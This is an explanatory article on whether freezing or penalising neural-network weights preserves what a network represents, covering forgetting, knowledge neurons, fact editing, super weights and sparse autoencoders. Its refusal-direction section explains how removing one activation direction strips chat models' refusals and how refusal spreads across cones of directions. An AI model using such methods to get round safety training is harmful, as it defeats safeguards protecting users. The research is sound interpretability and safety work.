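# Can Protecting a Neural Network's Parameters Preserve What It Has Learned to Represent? The Evidence For and Against

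## What does it mean to protect parameters in order to preserve meaning?

Parameter protection is a way of training a neural network further without losing what it has already learned. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Training on new examples changes them again, and the network can lose abilities that depended on the old values. Parameter protection is meant to prevent this by identifying the weights that an ability or concept depends on and limiting how much they can change while the rest are adjusted.

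### One small network

A network with two inputs, two neurons and one output has most of the parts that matter. Suppose it scores pictures of fruit for their likeness to a lemon, and its inputs are two measurements of each picture, yellowness and roundness, both between 0 and 1. A neuron is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes on one number. The first neuron here has a weight of 1 on yellowness and 0 on roundness, and the second has 0 and 1, so between them they pass the two measurements on unchanged. The output multiplies the first neuron's number by 3 and the second's by 1:

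score = 3 × yellowness + 1 × roundness

A picture with both measurements at 1 scores 4. The six weights (1, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1) are the network's parameters, and they stay the same for every picture. The numbers the neurons pass on are called activations, and they depend on the picture. Neurons that work side by side form a layer. Real networks have many layers, and their neurons usually apply a simple non-linear function to the sum before passing it on, which the lemon network doesn't do.

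Transformers, the design behind current language models, also have what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. This is a list of numbers that every layer takes its input from and adds its result to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original input and everything the earlier layers have added, so a change to an early layer can affect every later one.

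### Features and directions

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, use the word "feature" for a pattern or concept that a network represents internally. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activity predict whether the concept is present, and that changing this activity change the network's behaviour related to the concept. But researchers use the term loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that are called features, including single neurons and whole components of a computation.

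The commonest working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction. In the lemon network the two activations for a picture fix a point on a plane, with one axis for each neuron. More yellowness moves the point along the first axis, so yellowness has the direction (1, 0) in activation space. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write the general case as a sum:

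a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

Here a(x) is the list of activations for input x, each φ is the vector that encodes one feature, and each f(x) is the strength of that feature in x. A readout is a later computation that recovers f(x) from the activations. Real networks can represent more features than they have neurons by letting the feature vectors overlap, which is called superposition.

Parameter space, by contrast, has one dimension for each weight. The lemon network has six weights, so their values together are one point in six dimensions, and training moves that point. A direction in this space is a fixed combination of weight changes, such as raising the first weight and lowering the fifth by the same amount. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They think a single vector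 in parameter space implements the fact, even though the neurons involved may be spread over several layers. They have shown such vectors only in toy networks.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) distinguishes activations, which represent information, from weights, which take it in, transform it and pass it on. This difference makes a meaning hard to protect. Most interpretability methods find directions in activation space, but training changes only the parameters, so a protection rule has to act on them. Finding a feature's direction does not directly reveal which weights produce or use the feature. Those weights are easy to identify for yellowness in the lemon network, but identifying them in a network with billions of weights is a research problem.

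### Forgetting

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on new data. Its best-known side effect is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They taught a network the single-digit sums that contain a one, then trained it on the sums that contain a two. After a single round of training on the second set, the network no longer answered the first set properly. They tried remedies that included freezing certain weights, but none worked satisfactorily.

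Transformers behave the same way. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a two-million-parameter transformer on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. With standard training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one.

The lemon network shows how this can happen. Suppose we add a second output, for bananas, that uses the same two neurons, and that training the network on pictures of bananas lowers the first neuron's weight on yellowness from 1 to 0.2. The lemon output still has its old weights of 3 and 1, but the picture that used to score 4 now scores 3 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.6.

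Masip and colleagues sort such damage by whether later layers could repair it. A feature's vector may turn towards another feature's vector, or shrink while it overlaps with others. Either change makes the feature harder to tell apart from its neighbours, and no later layer can undo that. Later layers could repair the damage if the feature remains just as distinct but the readout no longer fits it. The lemon network has only this repairable kind of damage, because raising the output's weight from 3 to 15 restores every old score. In Masip and colleagues' simplified model, training does not change features that the new task never activates, and the worst case is a feature that both tasks use in opposite ways.

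Some forgetting has another cause, which no choice of weights to protect could remove. Marek and colleagues pretrained small language models on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changed predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, which the researchers attributed to a lack of spare capacity.

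People want to prevent forgetting for two main reasons. The first is to avoid retraining large models from scratch, which is extremely expensive. Continual learning, the study of networks that learn one thing after another, aims for models that can add new skills and facts without starting over. The second reason is safety. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and someone who later fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose may accidentally weaken that training. Marek and colleagues mention this danger only in passing, citing earlier work. If a few identifiable weights produced the refusals, a developer might be able to preserve that behavior by freezing those weights and training only the rest.

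A network that cannot change keeps its old skill but cannot learn a new one, so success has to mean both keeping the old skill and being able to learn. *What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) therefore reports both performance on the old task after fine-tuning (retention) and performance on the new task (acquisition).

### Three families of protection

Penalty methods add a term to the training objective that grows as important weights move away from their old values. Elastic weight consolidation is the classic example. Freezing methods hold chosen weights constant. *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (2026) describes them as leaving a small number of weights free for the new task. Projection methods let every weight change but remove the part of each update that lies along protected directions.

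Other remedies for forgetting do not restrict weights directly. The taxonomy in *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing continual-learning methods, includes replay, in which the network trains on old examples along with new ones. *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) notes that a penalty can also apply to the features instead of the parameters.

### What "preserved" can mean

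A network can keep the same outputs, internal features or mechanism, and keeping one does not guarantee keeping the others. Marek and colleagues treat forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. To compare features, researchers compare activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such comparisons, calls similarity in outputs functional similarity and similarity in activations representational similarity. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subset of the network's components with the connections between them.

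A second lemon network, with different weights, shows how far outputs and internal features can diverge:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 passes on | yellowness | yellowness + roundness |
| Neuron 2 passes on | roundness | yellowness − roundness |
| Output | 3 × neuron 1 + neuron 2 | 2 × neuron 1 + neuron 2 |
| Score | 3 × yellowness + roundness | 3 × yellowness + roundness |

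The two networks can't be distinguished by their scores, but only the first has a "yellowness neuron" that someone could freeze. In the second, yellowness has the direction (1, 1), so both neurons respond to it.

The same trick works in any network that, like this one, has two layers and no non-linear functions. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed such networks in *Not all solutions are created equal*. Multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the second layer's by its inverse changes the activations in between but not the outputs, because the two matrices cancel. This leaves so much freedom that they could choose weights that solve a classification task perfectly while the activations for the items trace the shape of an elephant. Two networks can also share their internal representation and compute different things with it.

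Their analysis also shows that a network's representation must reflect the task if the network has to tolerate random noise in its weights, and they found the same principle in simulations of non-linear networks. The solutions with the smallest weights likewise fix how similar the network's internal representations of any two inputs are. But the whole representation can still rotate freely, so the task does not determine which neuron or direction represents what. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues note that rotating a transformer's entire residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

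Networks can differ just as much when they arise from different training methods instead of being constructed algebraically. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other by ordinary gradient training. In the evolved network, separate parts of the computation handled separate aspects of the picture. The trained network split the same information into redundant pieces and tangled unrelated pieces together. When Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights, the images from evolved networks changed in far more meaningful ways than those from trained ones. A network that draws one image is a very small case, but it suggests why internal structure matters even when the outputs are perfect, since two networks with the same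 outputs may react quite differently when their weights change.

It is harder to measure whether a mechanism has survived. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) tries to do this for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, by scoring how much each attention head's role in a circuit degrades during fine-tuning on science questions. The model learned faster by imitating sample answers than by training on rewards, but imitation disrupted its circuits more and made it lose more of its earlier abilities. The study tested only one model on one task, and it found a correlation between circuit disruption and forgetting, which does not establish cause.

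Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exactly one of these two inputs is true". Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit allowed several valid interpretations. In such cases, "the same mechanism" has no definite meaning, even in principle, until someone specifies which candidate counts.

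### The claim in four steps

The idea that protecting parameters preserves meaning depends on four things being true.

1. A meaning has a location: some identifiable set of weights, or some direction in parameter space, carries it.
2. Researchers can find the location reliably, so that a repeat of the search on fresh data gives roughly the same answer.
3. Holding the location fixed holds the computation fixed.
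4. The computation, so preserved, still has its effect on behaviour.

The second lemon network challenges the idea that a meaning has a location, since no single neuron there represents yellowness, though yellowness still has a definite direction. The many circuits that Méloux and colleagues found raise doubts about whether a search for the right weights can be reliable, because two methods could each pass the usual tests and select different weights.

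Fixed weights do not guarantee a fixed computation. After banana training, the lemon output had exactly its old weights, but its scores fell because its inputs had changed. Aguilar states that a frozen group of neurons keeps its computation, for the same external inputs, if no path leads into it from weights that are still training. The residual stream normally keeps such paths open. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, make a similar point about mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Freezing the router's weights does not fix its choices, because the activations that reach it may change.

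Behaviour can also change while a computation stays intact. Suppose the program reports whichever fruit scores highest. The lemon score for a picture is still 4, but the new banana output gives it a 5, so the program now answers "banana". Similarly, a language model could still detect that a request is harmful but comply with it.

A protection rule can work even if this chain of reasoning fails. Marek and colleagues confirm that a lower learning rate, which makes every update smaller, reduces forgetting without identifying which weights carry the meaning. Good retention is therefore weak evidence that the protected weights carried it. Aguilar uses a control that provides a better test, in which protecting the chosen weights has to improve retention more than protecting an equal number picked at random.

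## Do single weights and neurons carry identifiable meanings?

Single neurons and single weights are the smallest parts of a network that could hold a meaning. If researchers could match them to concepts one by one, they could protect a concept just by freezing a list of weights. Some experiments suggest that such a list might exist, because changing a few neurons, or even one weight, can have a striking effect on a language model's output.

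Most of these experiments concern the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The layer's other part, attention, moves information between tokens. The MLP's first set of weights computes the activations of several thousand neurons from the residual stream. Its second set holds a list of numbers for each neuron, which the MLP multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the stream. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that the two sets work like the keys and values of a lookup table, where each key detects a pattern in the text and its value shifts the probabilities of the next word.

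### Neurons for plurals and facts

BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, has a neuron that seems to stand for the plural. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found it using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". Their search picked out this neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those", and never for nouns paired with "this" or "that". When they set its activation to zero, plural words became less probable and most singular words more probable. The effect extended to "both" and "several", which the search had not used.

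The search method comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which used it to look for facts. Dai and colleagues took 27,738 facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, and wrote each in about nine ways with the answer left blank. They then scored BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons on each sentence:

score = ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα = P(ā) − P(0)

Here ā is the neuron's normal activation, P(x) is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is x, and P′ is the slope of P. The score is therefore how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if this neuron's activation alone were set to zero. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on most wordings of the same fact.

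This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting their activations to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to about as many neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect. Facts about different relations, such as a capital city and a place of birth, shared hardly any neurons.

Dai and colleagues also tried to erase four relations by changing weights directly. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their outgoing weights to zero. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, increased by 37% to 141% on the targeted relations but by only 1% to 10% on the others.

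These effects are real and fairly specific, but the number of neurons per fact is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold for each relation until the average fell between two and five. A 29% cut also leaves most of the probability in place. When they used the neurons to replace facts with false ones, the new answer ranked first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none for random neurons.

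### Tracing facts to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers where a model recalls a fact. They used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 1,000 facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on each sentence:

1. The first run is normal, and the researchers record every activation.
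2. In the second run they add random noise to the tokens that name the subject ("The Space Needle"), which makes the correct answer less probable.
3. In the third run they keep the noise but put back a recorded activation at one token and layer, to see how much of the lost probability returns.

The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single layer's state at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15 of 48. Restoring only the MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated the procedure on a two-layer model trained on synthetic facts, and again the earlier MLP had the larger effect.

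Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts in the weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix of one MLP as a memory W. A vector k that represents the subject goes in, and a vector v that carries the subject's properties comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the output v* that would make the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

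The matrix C summarises the inputs that the layer usually receives. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, so the edited matrix stores the new fact. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the change small for other common inputs. Later editing methods prevent any change to the outputs for chosen inputs.

In tests on 7,500 false facts, ROME made the false answer more probable than the correct one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. It did little harm to the model's answers about similar subjects, where the correct answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of prompts after editing, compared with 78.1% before.

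A single MLP matrix can control a fact, but this isn't evidence that a few weights hold it, because ROME's update generally changes every number in the matrix. The update moves the weights along one direction in parameter space. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLPs, which would make the choice of layer arbitrary.

### Super weights

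*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that removing a single parameter can raise a language model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. The paper calls such parameters super weights.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment on five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues had published. They tested accuracy on four-choice science questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

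| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

The locations of these weights are also stable across different texts. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B, looked for the weights behind the largest spikes in activation, and found the same nine positions every time.

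But a super weight has no particular meaning. Removing it damages the model's predictions on text in general, so it is more like machinery that every concept depends on. Subramanian and colleagues compare super weights to fixed amplifiers. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar concentration of importance at a larger scale, in a very small number of these models' sub-networks.

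A super weight may not produce its effect alone. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) traces tokens with abnormally large activations to a leading singular vector, the input direction that a matrix amplifies most. The super weight may be the most visible entry in a larger pattern of this kind.

Super weights are hard to recognise by size. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, and saw practically no effect. They take this as evidence that super weights are not universal, but they may have missed the super weights in these models because they chose weights by size instead of searching for activation spikes, as Yu and colleagues had done.

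Subramanian and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo-1B on the science questions by training only its largest weights. Accuracy fell from 60.65% to about 25%, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix instead raised accuracy from 60.65% to 64.18%, though they ran this control only once.

They had more success with LoRA, a method that trains a compact correction to whole matrices. They applied it to the attention matrices, which left the super weights at their original values, and accuracy rose to 66.88%. A model can therefore learn a new task while its super weights are frozen. They did not test whether freezing them also preserves old skills.

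### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, in which features overlap and so have to share neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features. The most even arrangement places the three feature vectors 120 degrees apart:

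| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.866 | −0.866 |

Each row lists a neuron's weights on the three features, and each column is a feature's direction in activation space. Neuron 1 has a nonzero weight on all three features. If its activation is −0.5, either feature 2 or feature 3 could be present, and you need neuron 2's activation to tell which.

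The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how they overlap. It is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is −0.5 for every pair. Now suppose someone decides that neuron 1 is "the feature 1 neuron", because it responds most strongly to that feature, and freezes its weights. Further training then moves neuron 2's weight on feature 1 from 0 to 0.5. Feature 1's direction changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), and its cosine with feature 3 becomes

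(1 × −0.5 + 0.5 × −0.866) / √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ −0.83

The two features now point in nearly opposite directions, although neuron 1 still gives the same activation as before for every input. This affects any later computation that reads feature 3. Suppose the readout multiplies the activations by feature 3's own vector, (−0.5, −0.866), and adds up the results. With features 1 and 3 both at full strength, it used to give 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Now it gives 1 − 0.93 = 0.07, so feature 3 has almost disappeared from the readout, although none of the weights on feature 3 changed.

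Freezing both neurons would prevent this, but the layer could not learn anything. Freezing only the weights on feature 1 would still let the other two features drift towards it. The choice is even harder in a real network, because its features do not arrive as separate inputs with their own columns of weights. This is one reason researchers have turned from neurons to directions in activation space. They often look for these directions with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

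Knowledge neurons show signs of the same sharing. In Dai and colleagues' study, two facts about the same relation shared, on average, 1.23 of their roughly four neurons. A 2025 study by Yihong Liu and colleagues, cited by Subramanian and colleagues, found that the neurons for one relation also serve others, and that switching them off can affect knowledge of those relations. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compared ways of finding such neurons in a model that handles both images and text. The neurons that disturbed other knowledge least were also less effective at suppressing the target knowledge.

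### Different weights, same function

As the two lemon networks showed, different weights can compute the same function. Some of this freedom remains in networks with non-linear functions. If we swap two neurons in a layer, along with the weights that carry their activations to the next layer, the output stays the same. We can also rescale the weights of neurons that use ReLU, a common non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, because max(0, 2z) = 2 × max(0, z). If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network's output therefore doesn't change. For example, a neuron with an incoming weight of 0.4, an outgoing weight of 3 and no bias has the same effect on the next layer as one with weights of 0.8 and 1.5.

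So a weight's position and size mean nothing by themselves. But the neurons of one trained network could still have meanings despite the symmetries, because that network has a particular order and scale, which fine-tuning takes as its starting point.

In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that neurons keep their identity during fine-tuning. They shuffled the neurons in one layer of an image classifier, then trained the classifier for another 2% of its original training time. They could still match every neuron to its original by comparing weights. But they also found two neurons whose outputs had the same pattern on a test image even though their weights were practically unrelated, so similar outputs don't reliably indicate similar weights.

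The doubling symmetry can make ranking weights by size unreliable within a single network. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones moves the incoming weights up the ranking without changing the network's output. Setting a weight to zero has the same effect on the output before and after this rescaling, so the effect of removing a weight is a better test of its importance than its size.

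Engineers can use the freedom to reorder neurons. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) is about protecting a transformer's weights from hardware errors rather than from training. In the model's first layer, the most critical tenth of the attention weights clustered in a few attention heads and along certain rows or columns. The paper uses reordering to group the critical weights so that a system can protect them as a block. This works because the engineers know each neuron's new position.

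### Do these places hold the facts?

If a neuron holds a piece of knowledge, switching it off should change the model's answers. Niu and colleagues found that suppressing neurons associated with grammatical number reversed BERT's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less probable, although the word isn't grammatically plural. It can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often accompanies a plural. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together.

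Other researchers also got poor results with knowledge neurons. When Meng and colleagues tried Dai and colleagues' editing method on GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 28.7% of cases after editing, compared with 22.2% before.

ROME is much better at changing answers, so it is a stronger test of whether a fact has a location. If a fact is stored in a particular layer, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, completed correctly. They traced each fact to see which layers carried it, then used ROME to overwrite it at nine layers, one at a time.

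The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13).

This is less surprising given ROME's high success rate. On average, its edits achieved more than 96% of the largest possible effect at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or making it more probable, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation in edit success.

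Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. Because all layers add to the same residual stream, an edit to one layer can override what others have added. Tracing can still be correct, but they argue that it shows where information about a fact is present as the model runs, which may differ from where changing the weights would alter the answer.

Protection depends on the second question. If an edit at layer 5 can replace a fact that tracing places at layer 18, freezing layer 18 will not protect the fact while layer 5 is still training. Hase and colleagues did not test this directly. Accidental overwriting may also be less common, because ordinary fine-tuning does not target a specific fact as ROME does. Still, tracing alone does not show which weights need protection.

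A model can also represent one fact in several partly independent forms. After Niu and colleagues used ROME to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". When they edited the model to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

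Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the two directions of a fact need separate edits. Niu and colleagues go further and argue that MLP weights store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. Whether or not these patterns count as knowledge, a rule that protected one wording of a fact could leave the others unprotected.

### What removal tests can miss

Most of the evidence so far comes from ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what happens. The result can mislead when another part compensates, an effect researchers call self-repair. Suppose component A normally contributes 1 to the correct answer, and a backup B contributes max(0, 1 − A), which is normally 0. If we remove A, B's contribution rises to 1 and the total does not change. Removing only B doesn't change the total either, so ablating one component at a time would suggest that neither matters.

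In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss without further training. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found similar compensation in several model families when they removed single attention heads. The compensation was usually only partial, and its size varied greatly between prompts.

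Self-repair may explain why silencing a few neurons so rarely changes an answer, although none of the studies of knowledge neurons described here tested this. It also complicates protection, because a ranking based on single removals could miss a component that the network uses all the time but that has a good backup. If fine-tuning damages both, the network may lose the ability even though each component looked dispensable.

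Networks can also compensate through training. *Learnability and Privacy Vulnerability are Entangled in a Few Critical Weights* (Fang and Kim, ICLR 2026) studies attacks that reveal whether a particular picture was in an image classifier's training data. Fang and Kim scored each weight's contribution to this leak by multiplying its size by its gradient. Weights with high scores also tended to be important for accuracy. The correlation across all weights was 0.83 in ResNet18, a convolutional network, and 0.77 in a vision transformer.

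Fang and Kim then compared three treatments of the highest-scoring weights:

- Removing the weights and training the rest of the network caused a collapse in accuracy that further training could not repair.
- Resetting the weights to their values from before training, and then training only them, allowed a partial recovery.
- Resetting the weights in the same way, but freezing them and training all the others, restored accuracy even though the reset usually reduced the network to guesswork at first.

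With 0.1% of the weights reset, the loss on test pictures was 0.77 under the third treatment and 1.38 under the second (lower is better). Fang and Kim conclude that a critical weight's importance comes from its location, not its value.

This result goes against a simple form of parameter protection that aims to save the learned values of critical weights. The network could do without those values as long as the connections remained and the rest of the network could adjust to them. But removing a weight is the same as fixing it at zero, so the experiment compares two values, zero and the starting value. Zero may be especially harmful in normalisation layers, which held some of the highest-scoring weights. A weight there typically starts at 1 and scales a whole channel, so setting it to zero can shut the channel off.

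The recovery also depended on 40 further rounds of training on the original pictures. Someone who fine-tunes a language model usually has no access to its original training data and wants to keep an ability without teaching it again. In that situation, the old value of a weight may still matter because the other weights were trained to work with it.

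## Are directions in activation space stable enough to protect?

A feature that several neurons share can still have a definite direction in activation space, as yellowness did in the second lemon network. A protection rule could therefore restrict weight changes that would disturb the direction carrying a concept, instead of protecting particular neurons. For this to work, a second search of the same network should find roughly the same direction, since otherwise the rule protects an accident of the search. The direction should also keep its meaning as the network trains further, because developers usually have to choose which directions to protect before fine-tuning starts.

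### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Its loose form is that activations are weighted sums of feature vectors, as described earlier. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) adds two conditions to make it precise. Only a few features may be active on any one input, and their strengths must be recoverable from the activations even though there are more features than dimensions. The second condition depends on the first, because two activations can't determine three unknown strengths, but they can if only one of the three is above zero.

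Peng and colleagues prove that a network that meets these conditions has only one efficient set of features, if its inputs are varied enough. Any smaller set that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many features at once on some inputs. They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save a word by calling the pair a "sidewalktree", but would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

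If real networks met the theorem's conditions exactly, each concept would have one true direction, and the only problem would be finding it. The theorem does not show that real networks meet those conditions. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could even count as evidence against the hypothesis, since searches for features often give different results.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

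Most of these searches use sparse autoencoders, which rebuild one layer's activations from a few learned directions and leave the model's own weights as they are. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, use the common top-k version:

x̂ = D TopK(Ex + b) + c

1. The input x is the list of activations for one token. Each row of the matrix E is one feature's encoder direction, and Ex + b gives every feature a score.
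2. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. Stecher and colleagues use k = 32.
3. Each column of the matrix D is one feature's decoder direction. Multiplying by D adds up the decoder directions of the remaining features in proportion to their scores. Adding c gives the rebuilt activations x̂.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible.

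For the earlier layer with two neurons and three features, suppose the rows of E and the columns of D are the three feature vectors, k is 1, and b and c are zero. When feature 2 is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.866) and the scores are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. TopK keeps only the second score, so the rebuilt activations are again (−0.5, 0.866).

The full set of decoder directions is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. Training optimizes only how accurately the activations are rebuilt, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most.

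### The refusal direction

The best evidence that a direction in activation space can control behaviour came from a simpler method. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the average of a chat model's activations on harmful requests and subtracted the average on harmless ones. The difference is a vector r. They then removed this direction from the residual stream at every layer and every token:

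h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

Here h is the list of activations and r̂ is r scaled to length 1. For example, if r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), the part of h along r̂ has length 2, and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6).

The chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from a standard test set. With the refusal direction removed, they refused far less and produced unsafe answers. Adding the same direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Together, these results show that the direction causally affects refusal.

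It does not show that this is the only direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. A cone contains every combination of a few basis vectors with weights of zero or more. To check each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and measured how often harmful requests succeeded when they removed each direction.

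*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal and similar non-compliance and finds that they have different directions in activation space. Yet pushing the activations along any of these directions gives much the same balance between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affects the style of the refusal.

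Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual models, describes a 2025 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the request and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some attacks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Protecting only the harmfulness direction would therefore not guarantee refusals.

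The cones create a similar problem. If removing any one of many directions weakens refusal, a rule that protects only r leaves the others unprotected. The rule would have to protect the whole cone, and a researcher would first have to know how large the cone is.

### Different seeds, different features

Refusal is unusual because researchers can write down examples of it in advance. For most other features, they depend on sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different features, even when they differ only in the random seed that determines their starting weights.

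The agreement between two dictionaries depends on what counts as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures. The loosest is the average cosine between each feature's decoder direction and the closest one in the other dictionary. A stricter measure is the share of features whose cosine with that closest direction exceeds 0.7. The strictest pairs the features one to one twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. It counts a feature only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7.

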